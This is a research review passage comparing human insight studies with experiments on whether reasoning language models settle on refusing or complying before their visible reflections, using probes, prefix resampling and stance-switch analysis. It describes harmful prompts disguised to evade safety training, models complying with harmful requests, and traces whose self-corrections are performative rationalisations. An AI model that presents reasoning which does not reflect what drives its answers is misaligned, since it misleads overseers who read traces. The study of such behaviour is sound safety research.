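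So the feeling of insight goes with a steeper rise in warmth, at least for these riddles. But Kizilirmak and colleagues acknowledge that ratings five seconds apart can't show whether warmth stayed flat and then jumped or rose slowly and then surged. Hedne and colleagues had 51 students work out how magic tricks were done and found no difference in warmth between solutions with and without insight.

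*How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments* (Laukkonen and Tangen, 2018) tested whether warmth ratings and self-reports identify the same solutions as insights. Eighty students tried 20 verbal puzzles each. Students with more sudden warmth patterns also reported more insights (a correlation of 0.61), but for individual solutions the correlation was only 0.08. A breakdown of the solutions suggests somewhat more agreement. Students reported an insight for about 76% of solutions where warmth had stayed flat and about 51% where it had risen. Laukkonen and Tangen point out that someone can feel steady progress on a wrong approach and then suddenly see the right one. Their warmth would rise gradually even though the insight was sudden.

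### Watching the representation change

Warmth ratings measure how close people feel to an answer, so researchers need a different test to find out whether people already have part of it. Smith and Kounios (1996) concluded that people solve anagrams in an all-or-none way, with no partial information about the solution before they find it. Novick and Sherman (2003) found evidence of a gradual build-up. They showed people anagrams for too short a time to solve them and asked for a snap judgement on whether each one had a solution. People judged more accurately the longer they saw the letters. The two results may be compatible, since a person could sense that some letters will make a word without knowing any part of the word.

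Eye movements offer a more direct view of what people are considering. In an anagram study by Ellis and colleagues (2011), one of the letters didn't belong in the answer. People began to look at that letter less and less several seconds before they had the solution. The same gradual pattern appeared whether or not they said the answer had come to them suddenly. This is the clearest evidence that a change can build up while the solution still feels sudden.

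However, Ellis and colleagues averaged over many people, which can make sudden changes look gradual. Suppose ten people each switch abruptly to the right approach, one in the first tenth of the available time, one in the second, and so on. The average rises steadily although nobody changed gradually. Other researchers have therefore classified the pattern for each person or each solution. Cushen and Wiley (2012) repeatedly asked people how important each part of a puzzle was. Danek, Williams and Wiley (2018) did the same with verbs describing what a magician might be doing. Bilalić and colleagues tracked eye movements on the matchstick problem.

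| Study | Task | Sudden | Gradual | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cushen and Wiley | Rearranging a triangle of circles | 68% | 32% | none |
| Danek, Williams and Wiley | Explaining magic tricks | 14% | 10% | 76% |
| Bilalić and colleagues | Matchstick equation | 27% | 54% | 19% |

The figures vary too much to give a general rate of sudden insight. They show that insight can arrive suddenly or build up gradually, sometimes on the same problem.

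Bilalić and colleagues divided each student's working time into ten equal parts. On average, those who solved the problem began to look more at the plus sign about 60% of the way through, well before they had the answer. Students who turned to it earlier rated their solution as less sudden and less surprising. Unlike in the anagram study, people's feelings matched the process fairly well. Bilalić and colleagues think the difference may be due to time. People solved most of the anagrams within a few seconds, so some of them may have had too little time between ignoring the extra letter and finding the answer to feel any Aha! at all.

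Students can look at the plus sign without realising that it can change. Those who were still stuck after five minutes received a hint that they could also change the operators (the plus and equals signs). They then looked at the operators more, but only two solved the problem within the next 20 seconds. So people can have a better representation of the problem and still need to search for the solution. Some of the gradual patterns could therefore be a sudden change of approach followed by a search.

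### An Aha! without restructuring

*Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments* (Wiley and Miller, 2026) reports that students had the strongest Aha! moments when their first idea was already correct. The study gave 377 students four puzzles, two of them false equations made of matchsticks. The students wrote down the first move they thought of, tried to solve the puzzle, and then rated how much of an Aha! moment they had felt. Those who recovered from a wrong start gave lower ratings than those who started correctly, and on the two equations they rated the feeling no higher than students who got the answer wrong. If the Aha! experience came from restructuring, the students who recovered from a wrong start should have given the highest ratings.

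Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some students may have restructured the problem before they wrote anything down. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Aha! feeling signals restructuring. The two propose that people infer an Aha! from cues such as how easily the answer came and how pleased they are with it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

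People also have Aha! experiences about wrong answers. Danek and Wiley showed 70 students 37 magic tricks and asked them to explain each trick and rate their explanations. Some false explanations came with an Aha!, although correct ones tended to feel more sudden, more pleasant and more certain. An Aha! is some evidence that an answer is right, but it can make a mistake harder to give up. In the experiment by Hedne and colleagues, people were more likely to choose their wrong explanation again on a later test if it had come with an Aha! Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues found in *The illusion of insight* (2023) that even detailed warnings reduced false Aha! moments but didn't eliminate them.

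People can feel an Aha! without solving the problem themselves. Kizilirmak and colleagues showed participants the answers to riddles they had failed to solve, and participants reported an Aha! for 57% of those riddles, compared with 76% of the riddles they had solved.

People remember solutions better when they found them with an Aha!, and some researchers took this as a sign that restructuring had given people a deeper understanding. Danek and Wiley (2020) tested this idea in *What causes the insight memory advantage?* by tracking how people's view of each magic trick changed as they tried to solve it. The advantage came from being right, feeling certain and enjoying the process. It didn't seem to depend on whether the restructuring was sudden.

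### Does thinking aloud prevent insight?

Most of this research asks people to report on their thinking, which could interfere with insight. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts that simply voicing one's thoughts doesn't interfere. But Schooler and colleagues argued that if the important steps in insight can't be put into words, talking may draw attention to the steps that can and crowd out the rest.

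In the first experiment, researchers interrupted students two minutes into each puzzle. Students who then wrote down how they had been trying to solve it solved 35.6% of the puzzles, while those who did a crossword solved 45.8%. The crossword might have helped by giving people a break, so the second experiment added a group that worked without interruption. That group solved 51.2%, compared with 47.5% for the crossword group and 37.3% for those who wrote about their strategies. Since the break had not helped, the writing must have made students worse at solving the puzzles.

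Those students had to describe their strategies, and Ericsson and Simon would expect that to affect performance. The third and fourth experiments were stricter tests because students only had to say whatever crossed their minds. Thinking aloud again made them worse at insight puzzles but not at ordinary logical problems of similar difficulty. In the fourth experiment, the gap between students who thought aloud and those who didn't was 35 percentage points on insight puzzles and less than 2 on the logical problems. If talking were merely distracting or stressful, it should have affected both kinds of problem.

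Schooler and colleagues used only three insight puzzles in the last two experiments, chosen because they had shown the largest effects earlier, so the 35-point gap can't be taken as typical of insight puzzles. They also prompted students who had been silent for 15 seconds to keep talking. People often fall silent just before an insight, as Helen Durkin observed in 1937, so a prompt at that moment could interfere with solving the puzzle more than the talking itself does.

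In the fourth experiment, thinking aloud also lowered success on ordinary problems, by 29 percentage points, among students who had been advised to try a different approach if they felt stuck. Schooler and colleagues suspect that the advice made students search their memories for something they had missed, even when the obvious approach would have worked. The effect of thinking aloud may therefore depend on how a person tackles a problem rather than on the kind of problem.

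Other researchers didn't find the effect. Macchi (2025) describes an experiment in which Fleck and Weisberg compared people who thought aloud with people who worked silently and found no difference in solution rates on any of their insight problems. The recordings suggested that people used a variety of methods, with no sharp line between insight and analysis. In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty gave 40 people in each condition a mix of insight and ordinary problems, some verbal and some spatial. Thinking aloud did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how many spatial puzzles each experiment included.

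Supporters of the special-process view reply that if inner speech gets in the way of insight, keeping it busy with something else should help. Ball and colleagues had people repeat irrelevant words or listen to irrelevant speech while they worked. Both groups did better on insight problems than people who worked in silence or thought aloud. The business-as-usual view doesn't easily explain why a distraction would help. But the result doesn't show that thinking aloud is worse than silence, which was the original point of dispute.

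Together, the experiments suggest that talking can interfere with some puzzles under some conditions, but they don't support a general rule. Fleck and Weisberg note in *The Use of Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight* that if talking interfered with insight problems broadly, that would cast doubt on using recordings of people thinking aloud to study insight at all.

### Three events that need three measurements

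Much of the disagreement comes from treating three events as one: a solution forms, the representation of the problem changes, and the person announces that something has changed. These can happen at different times, and one can happen without the others.

On the matchstick problem, many students turned to the plus sign long before they had an answer, so a change in representation can come well before the solution. People can also produce a solution without recognising it, as a few students did when they wrote the correct answer in their notes on one of the puzzles used by Schooler and colleagues. Wiley and Miller's students often reported an Aha! when they had no wrong approach to abandon.

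Each event needs its own measurement. An experimenter can find out when a solution forms by interrupting people and testing what they already know, as Novick and Sherman did. Eye movements and repeated ratings give some idea of when the representation changes. A think-aloud recording gives the time of the announcement, but not of the other two events.

A reasoning trace has the same limitation. In the invented trace about the mother's phone, the model announces a concern with "Wait, could this be misused?" By then, it may have been treating the request as one about secret tracking since the first sentence, and a refusal may already have been almost certain. Or neither change may have happened yet, and the sentence may help bring them about. Finding out whether models commit to an answer suddenly or gradually requires measuring their activations and answers. If the change was gradual, the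 sentence could still be a true report that the model had become less willing to help, even though "wait" wrongly suggests that the change had just happened.

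## Has the model decided whether to refuse before it starts to reflect?

Researchers can probe a model's activations and run the same request many times to check whether it decides to refuse or comply before it starts to reflect. Ri and colleagues did both and concluded that the outcome is largely fixed at the start and that the model mostly uses the trace to rationalise it. Yamaguchi and colleagues, however, found that the trace does influence whether a model refuses. Both groups tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement.

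### Predicting a refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues studied four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised to get past safety training, because the more cautious models seldom comply with the requests in standard tests. They also used 6,750 benign prompts, many of which look harmful. Each model answered every prompt once, and a final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers judged it to be one.

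Next, they trained a probe to predict the outcome from the activations at the first token of the trace, before the model had written any visible reasoning. They tested the probe only on prompts that weren't in its training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models (0.90 to 0.97 in their table for harmful and benign prompts together). The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of refusals and the share of compliances it predicts correctly, was between 76% and 88%.

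A second probe received only the text of the first token and did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, help to explain why. They sampled many responses to harmful prompts from two distilled models, small models that learned to reason by imitating the traces of a larger one (here DeepSeek-R1). Nearly all the responses opened with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. Such a common opening can't separate refusals from compliances, but the activations at that word also depend on the whole prompt.

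To find out where the signal comes from, Ri and colleagues trained further probes at 20 points along the prompt. Predictions were weak for most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. This makes sense, since the last words of a request can change its meaning, and the end of the prompt is where the model has to prepare its first token. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, also found an early signal. A simple probe on activations from early in the trace predicted whether the final response would be safe better than monitors that read the text.

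Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart refusing and complying traces were at each point, using

*J* = ‖μ_R − μ_C‖² / *s*²

where μ_R and μ_C are the average activations of traces that end in refusal and in compliance, and *s*² is the total variation within the two groups. *J* was high at the first token, dropped through the middle of the trace and rose again at the end. Five more models, including one with 32 billion parameters, showed the same valley. The dip doesn't have to mean that the models became undecided. Activations in the middle of a trace also reflect whatever sentence the model happens to be writing, which adds variation within each group and makes *J* smaller.

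### What is still open after a fifth of the trace?

A prediction at the first token could still go wrong if the model later changed course. To see how often this might happen, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from every prefix. If *q* is the refusal rate at a prefix, their *continuation variance* is the average over prefixes of 4*q*(1 − *q*):

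E[4*q*(1 − *q*)]

If the model refuses half the time from some prefix, that prefix contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which is the maximum. A prefix with a refusal rate of 0.95 contributes 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, and so does one with a refusal rate of 0.05. (With only eight answers per prefix, even a fair coin would average 0.875 rather than 1.)

At 20% of the trace, the continuation variance was already below 0.2 for all four models, and it fell further as the prefixes grew longer. Most prefixes were therefore already close to a fixed outcome. An average of about 0.2 could mean that nearly every prefix leads to one outcome in 95% of its continuations, or that one prefix in five is evenly split and the rest are completely settled.

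The implication for the remaining 80% of the trace depends on how the researchers obtained the answers. In describing the experiment, they say only that they sampled final responses from each prefix. In an appendix on thinking budgets, they cut the trace at the same kind of points and force the model to answer immediately, so the continuation variance probably comes from forced answers too, although they don't say so outright.

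The low variance shows only that a model forced to answer after a fifth of its trace answers consistently. With more time to think, it might answer just as consistently the other way. If the models had resumed thinking before they answered, low variance would mean that the rest of the trace nearly always led to the same outcome, whatever the model wrote in it. A later reflection could then affect the outcome only if the model wrote something like it almost every time.

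Suppose the model in the invented trace about the mother's phone is cut off after sentence 2, where it plans to help, and complies in 19 of 20 forced answers. When cut off after sentence 4, where it mentions the risk of stalking, it refuses in 19 of 20. The variance is 0.19 at both points, even though the outcome has reversed, because the formula gives the same value for 19 compliances as for 19 refusals.

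The appendix suggests that some answers do change as the trace goes on. When Ri and colleagues let the models use more of their traces, most complied more often with both harmful and benign prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often. Much of that shift could still happen within the first fifth of the trace. Forcing the models to keep thinking past their natural stopping point made little difference.

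### Turning thinking off

The most direct way to test whether the whole trace affects refusal is to remove it. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and labelled each set by whether most of its answers refused. The two labels matched for between 70% and 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign.

When thinking changed the label, it didn't make any of the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Careful deliberation would ideally reduce both kinds of error. This is evidence about the quality of the reflection, but it doesn't show that the models had already decided, since the thinking still changed the outcome.

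Majority labels also don't reflect the size of a change. A prompt whose refusal rate falls from 0.95 to 0.55 keeps its label, while one that moves from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison counting any change in refusal rate, and again using the average size of the change. Their conclusion mostly held, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

Whether a change in 3% to 30% of prompts is small depends on how many could have changed. If 70% of the prompts are clear-cut for a model, a changed label on the other 30% would mean that thinking decided every case in doubt. Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts, but a particular model may still give the same answer every time to a prompt that is difficult for models in general.

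### Five traces for the same prompt

Yamaguchi and colleagues started by looking at how traces differ. They had four models write five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and then give five answers from each finished trace. They included 500 borderline prompts because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused so many of the others. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models, also scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed and convincing harmful answer.

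They compared the standard deviation of scores among all the answers to a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that follow the same trace.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from the same trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

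If the prompt alone determined the outcome, every trace would lead to the same mix of answers, and holding the trace fixed would make little difference. A hidden decision made before the trace also cannot explain why two runs of the same prompt diverge, because both runs start from the same activations and differ only once the software draws different tokens. If one trace reliably leads to refusal and another to compliance, something in the text of the two traces must be responsible.

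However, the percentages probably overstate the effect, because averaging standard deviations exaggerates the reduction when one outcome is rare. Suppose that 24 of a model's 25 answers to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. Four of the five traces show no variation and the fifth has a standard deviation of 0.40, so the average within traces is 0.08. That is a 59% reduction, even if the one odd answer had nothing to do with its trace. For evenly split prompts, chance alone would produce a reduction of only about a tenth. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, so its 93% is the least reliable of the percentages.

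The results for individual prompts are more convincing. For a prompt asking for help with a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten answers from each of five GPT-OSS-20B traces. The answers averaged 1.00 for one trace, 0.95 for another and 0.00 for the other three, a split that would almost never happen by chance.

But a finished trace often includes an explicit decision, and it is not surprising that a model refuses when it has just written that it must. To find out when the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues also went through some traces sentence by sentence, sampling ten free continuations at each point.

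### Openings that decide the outcome

In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence was sometimes enough to determine the outcome. For some prompts, openings with nearly the same meaning led to opposite outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues then gave the same opening sentences to the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same larger model, and saw much the same pattern. One of their prompts asks for a hoax website, and another asks for insulting comments about a classmate. The scores are averages over 15 runs.

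| How the trace opens | Distilled Llama | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay, so I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "Okay, so the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The model needs to come up with comments for a classmate's posts | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| The user is asking for eight insulting comments for a classmate's profile | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The models tended to comply when the opening treated the request as their own task, and to refuse when it described the request as something a user wanted. There are exceptions, and some openings differ in other ways. In the classmate example, the opening that led to compliance also leaves out the word "insulting".

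These openings don't mention harm or policy, so they aren't safety reflections, but they can determine whether the model refuses before it has raised any concern. If a trace begins by describing the user's request and later includes "Wait, this could hurt someone", the reader will naturally assume that this concern led to the refusal. But the opening phrase, which readers wouldn't think to examine, may have made the refusal almost certain several sentences earlier.

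GPT-OSS-20B settled more gradually over the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be part of the reason, since a model that learns by copying traces could learn to imitate deliberation without fully using it. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for good results, which might make it more likely to use what it writes. However, GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice the size of the distilled models, so the comparison can't show whether training or size explains the difference. Much of the research on traces uses distilled models, and if distillation is part of the reason, the results may not apply to models trained in other ways.

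### How both findings can be true

Ri and colleagues trained their probe on one answer per prompt, so they measured how well it distinguishes between prompts. It can hardly distinguish between runs of the same prompt. If two runs begin with the same first token, their activations at that token are identical, so the probe must give both the same score, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. At best, it can estimate how likely the model is to refuse that prompt.

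Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, works this out for probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. Some of the pairs of cases that AUROC compares come from the same problem and others from different problems, so

AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. With one attempt per problem there are no such pairs, λ is 0, and the result says nothing about differences between attempts.

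The gap between the two parts can be very large. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a trace, and it reached an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. When Bulut tested it on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, comparing only attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. A probe that Bulut trained for such comparisons reached 0.556, slightly above chance, after 32 tokens.

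In another test, Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 was successful, using only the model's results on its other attempts at the same problem. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace. Ri and colleagues don't report a comparable baseline for refusals.

Bulut treats information about the problem as a nuisance to be removed. When studying refusals, that information is part of the answer, because a model that refuses a certain prompt every time has in effect decided before it starts to write. But we can't tell from a high AUROC how many prompts are like that, as a small example shows.

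Suppose a model always refuses 30 prompts out of 100, always complies with another 30, and refuses each of the remaining 40 half the time. A perfect probe scores these three groups 1, 0 and 0.5. If the model answers each prompt once and refuses 20 of those 40, there are 50 refusals and 50 compliances, which make 2,500 pairs of one refusal and one compliance. A pair with tied scores counts as half.

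| Refusal came from | Compliance came from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt the model always refuses | Any prompt | 30 × 50 = 1,500 | 1,500 |
| An open prompt | A prompt the model always complies with | 20 × 30 = 600 | 600 |
| An open prompt | An open prompt | 20 × 20 = 400 | 200 |

The AUROC is 2,300 / 2,500 = 0.92. If the probe has to make a yes-or-no prediction and treats every open prompt as a refusal, it correctly predicts all 50 refusals and 30 of the 50 compliances, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. Both figures are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues found, even though the outcome for 40 of the 100 prompts is a coin toss until the model starts to write. We can't conclude that 40% of their prompts were open, because some of a real probe's mistakes will be on prompts whose outcome was fixed.

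Low continuation variance fits the example as well. Let *p* be the refusal rate for a prompt and *q* the refusal rate after one particular prefix. Since *p* is the average of *q* over all the prefixes the model might write, the total variance splits into two parts:

4*p*(1 − *p*) = E[4*q*(1 − *q*)] + 4 Var(*q*)

The first term on the right is the continuation variance, and the second is how much a prompt's prefixes differ in refusal rate. Suppose that, after a fifth of the trace, half the prefixes of each open prompt have a refusal rate of 0.95 and half have a rate of 0.05. For those prompts the equation becomes 1 = 0.19 + 0.81, so the early part of the trace has removed most of the uncertainty. Averaged over all 100 prompts, the continuation variance is 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.076, well below 0.2.

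The two sets of measurements therefore don't conflict, since the same model could produce an accurate probe at the first token, a low continuation variance after a fifth of the trace, and a large drop in variation once an experimenter fixes the trace. Reading the trace as mere rationalisation goes too far, because continuation variance would also be low if the model decided in the first few sentences of the trace. Eight traces per prompt would be enough to estimate the second term of the equation, but Ri and colleagues report only the first.

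### What the probe may be detecting

Even for prompts with a fixed outcome, the probe may be detecting that the model recognises a request as dangerous, which could happen before it decides what to do. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tests this by putting a medical model's internal states into words as it reads and answers unsafe clinical requests. Signs of concern appeared during reading for 11 of the 14 requests that the model refused, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it began to answer. When the model gave in to an unsafe request, its internal states showed the same concern but no signs of refusal.

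The numbers are small and the model is specialised. Still, if concern usually leads to refusal, a probe that detects only concern will predict refusals quite well. It will fail when the model recognises the danger and goes ahead anyway, which is when reflection would be most useful.

Probes can also detect what a model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it named a wrong candidate. Their probe identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, hardly better than the 19% expected from guessing. When Qwen3-8B answered exam questions in thinking mode, the final answer was easier to identify than the candidate about to be named. The two set-ups differed in many ways, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine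 which difference was responsible.

*J* could well rise at the end of the trace because the probe is detecting the words of the refusal the model is about to write. At the first token, that refusal is usually still hundreds of words away, but the probe might be detecting the trace's opening sentence, which can decide the outcome in distilled models. The probe would then be predicting the refusal from how the trace begins, rather than from a decision that doesn't depend on the trace.

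Experimenters can test whether activations at the first token matter by changing them. Yang and colleagues compared distilled models with ordinary chat models from the same families. The two kinds of model showed partly similar refusal-related activation while processing a harmful prompt, but in the distilled models it dropped at the first token they generated. Adding refusal-related activation back at that position reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 37% to 7% in the distilled Llama model and from 49% to 15% in the distilled Qwen model.

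A single word had a similar effect. When the trace began with a safety-related token, such as "Safety", instead of the usual "Okay", harmful compliance fell to 4% and 20%. The prompts hadn't changed, so they can't have fixed the outcome on their own. However, the models would almost never have started with that word themselves, so the experiment shows how easily the start of a trace can redirect them, but not how often this happens in normal use. One word is also hardly a reflection, and it seems to have worked without the model weighing anything first.

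### Which prompts leave room for reflection?

A reflection can help decide whether a model refuses only if the outcome is still open when the model writes it. For some prompts the outcome is never open, and *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives an idea of which prompts leave it open. Four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at various levels of randomness. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label.

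Answers were least stable when it was debatable whether the request does any harm. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests with alarming words such as "bomb" were more stable than average, and requests of several sentences were less stable.

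Part of this is measurement error. Between 5% and 12% of prompts received different labels even with the randomness turned off, when the answers should hardly differ, and Larsen traces some of these cases to inconsistent labelling. The models were ordinary chat models, so the results show which kinds of request tend to be ones that could go either way, but not how a reasoning trace affects the decision.

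The measurements by Yamaguchi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often reasoning models' answers to the same prompt vary. On a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, so the distilled Llama model's average standard deviation of 0.212 means that its answers varied for at least about 42% of prompts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the equivalent minimum is about 9%. Some of that variation will be between more and less detailed harmful answers, with no refusals.

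Models that reason for longer may have decided less before they start. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict how often GPT-OSS would answer a question correctly, based on its activations before it had written anything. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers set the model to reason more. If refusals follow the same pattern, a probe at the first token should predict them less accurately for models that think at length about a request. But success at a difficult problem may depend on the reasoning in a way that refusal doesn't.

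Even when the outcome is still open, models seldom correct reasoning that has turned harmful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that the reasoning of four models stayed largely safe on most prompts, but when it did turn harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too. This fits the finding by Ri and colleagues that most changes of stance in a trace have no significant effect on the outcome.

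The invented trace for the borderline request about the mother's phone begins with "The user wants to see where their mother's phone is", which describes a user's request, like the openings that led the distilled models to refuse. In one of those models, that sentence might already have made a refusal nearly certain, even though the request has no alarming words and looks like one of the open cases. "Wait, could this be misused?" would then come too late to affect the decision. In a model that decides more gradually, as GPT-OSS-20B does, the same question could still change the outcome.

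## Does a self-corrective sentence change what the model does?

A model that writes "I should not help with this" will probably refuse, but the sentence may not be what caused the refusal. In an experiment by Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. When a trace contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model turned the applicant down 99% of the time, but the earlier text had already determined the decision and the sentence had almost no effect. To find out whether a self-correction matters, researchers have to compare the outcomes just before it with the outcomes just after it.

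### Measuring a change of stance

Ri and colleagues made this comparison for the same four open-weight models they had probed at the first token. They sampled four traces for each of 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts, then split the traces into sentences. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labelled every sentence, and the majority label counted. The label was −1 if the sentence leaned towards refusing or raised a safety concern, +1 if it leaned towards complying, and 0 if it did neither.

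A switch is a change from one leaning to the other. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace after the last sentence with the old stance and again after the last sentence with the new one. They sampled 100 final answers from each prefix and calculated the refusal rates, *q*_pre and *q*_post. The signed shift is

Δ = *s* (*q*_post − *q*_pre)

where *s* is +1 if the text turns from complying to refusing and −1 if it turns the other way. A positive Δ means that the answers moved in the same direction as the text.

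In the invented trace about the mother's phone, sentence 1 is neutral, sentence 2 leans towards complying, and sentences 3 to 5 lean towards refusing. The trace switches direction once, so the experimenter cuts it after sentence 2 and after sentence 5. Suppose the model refuses in 40 of 100 answers from the earlier cut and in 92 of 100 from the later one. Then Δ = 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, with a standard error of about 0.06, so chance can't explain the difference.

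If the trace continued with "But the user has explained about the dementia, so I can help after all", the stance would change again. If the refusal rate then fell from 0.92 to 0.60, Δ would be −1 × (0.60 − 0.92) = 0.32, which is also positive because the answers shifted in the direction the new sentence indicated.

Now suppose the model refuses in 98 of 100 answers after sentence 2 and in 99 of 100 after sentence 5. The prefix is locked, and Δ is only 0.01, well within sampling error.

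A prefix can also be locked into compliance. If the model refuses in 3 of 100 answers before the switch and 4 of 100 after it, then it almost always explains how to hide the tracking even after writing that it should not. A developer should worry about this far more than about a model that was always going to refuse, but Ri and colleagues count both as locked.

The test treats sentences 3 to 5 as a single switch, so it measures their combined effect rather than the effect of the word "wait". Because sentence 5 contains an explicit decision, a large shift can't be attributed to the question in sentence 3 alone. A shift close to zero is more informative, since it means even the explicit decision made little or no difference.

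### How often a switch matters

Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, changed stance at least once. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* compares reasoning that stays safe throughout to a rubber stamp, because the model doesn't explore any alternative.

Ri and colleagues found that 71% to 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters of all switches occurred when the prefix was already locked. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the stated direction 87% to 98% of the time. Most switches were ineffective for both harmful and benign prompts.

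The averages differ widely between models. The last column of the table gives the fraction of switches that were effective.

| Model | Switches per trace | Effective switches per trace | Share effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

Effective switches are rare in all four models, at one per 5 to 11 traces. The models differ much more in how often they waver without effect. GPT-OSS-20B wavers least, and its switches are the most likely to have an effect, which fits the finding by Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi that this model settles on an outcome gradually.

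Olmo-3-7B-Think averages 1.43 switches per trace, but at most 34% of its traces contain any, so those that do must average at least four. If a trace changes stance four times and only one change affects the answer, three quarters of its switches are performative, even though the trace contains a reflection that mattered. The share of wavering traces with at least one effective switch could therefore be well above the figures in the table.

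A locked prefix isn't always final either. In one model, 29% of switches had a significant effect, but at most 27% of any model's switches occurred at prefixes that weren't locked, so some switches must have changed the outcome from a locked prefix. In Qwen3-8B, only 8% of switches had an effect, although about a quarter came while the outcome was still open. Most of the switches in that quarter therefore made no detectable difference.

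### Errors in the labels

The results depend on whether the labelling models identified real changes of stance. In a check on a sample of traces, all three models gave the same label to 64% of sentences and three different labels to about 1%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was a respectable 0.64. Taking the majority label removes some of the errors.

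The remaining labelling errors could make switches look less effective than they are. If the labelling models mislabel one sentence in a long run of refusing text as compliant, they create two false switches, neither of which will affect the answer. Agreement was lowest for Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think (0.57 and 0.58), which have the most switches and the smallest share of effective ones, and highest for GPT-OSS-20B (0.71), which has the fewest switches and the largest share of effective ones. This pattern would be expected if some of the ineffective switches were labelling errors, but four models are too few to be sure.

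The label definitions cause another problem, because any sentence that raises a safety concern counts as leaning towards refusal. A model might write, "Hidden tracking can be abusive, so I'll add a note about consent." That sentence could count as a switch, although the plan is still to help. The note would change the answer, possibly for the better, but the classifiers would label the answer as compliance with or without it, so Δ would be zero.

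*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a sentence as safety-aware only if it identifies the request as harmful and gives that as a reason not to help. "Wait, could this be misused?" wouldn't qualify. Applying this rule would probably yield fewer switches, and a larger share of them might be effective. But it would also exclude the tentative questions that make a trace look reflective.

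### Small effects

A hundred answers per prefix are enough to detect a large shift in the refusal rate but not a small one. When the refusal rate is near 0.5, the rates for the two prefixes have to differ by about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If a reflection raises the refusal rate from 0.45 to 0.55, the test will miss the effect about 70% of the time, and the reflection will be misclassified as performative.

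Effects of this size may be common. In the job-applicant experiment, Macar and colleagues grouped similar sentences from hundreds of traces and measured the average change in the interview rate after each kind of sentence. Even the most influential kinds, such as reminders that the question was only whether to interview the person, changed the rate by no more than 7.5 percentage points. A switch can span several sentences and so have a larger effect, but the test that Ri and colleagues used would usually miss a real shift of 7.5 points.

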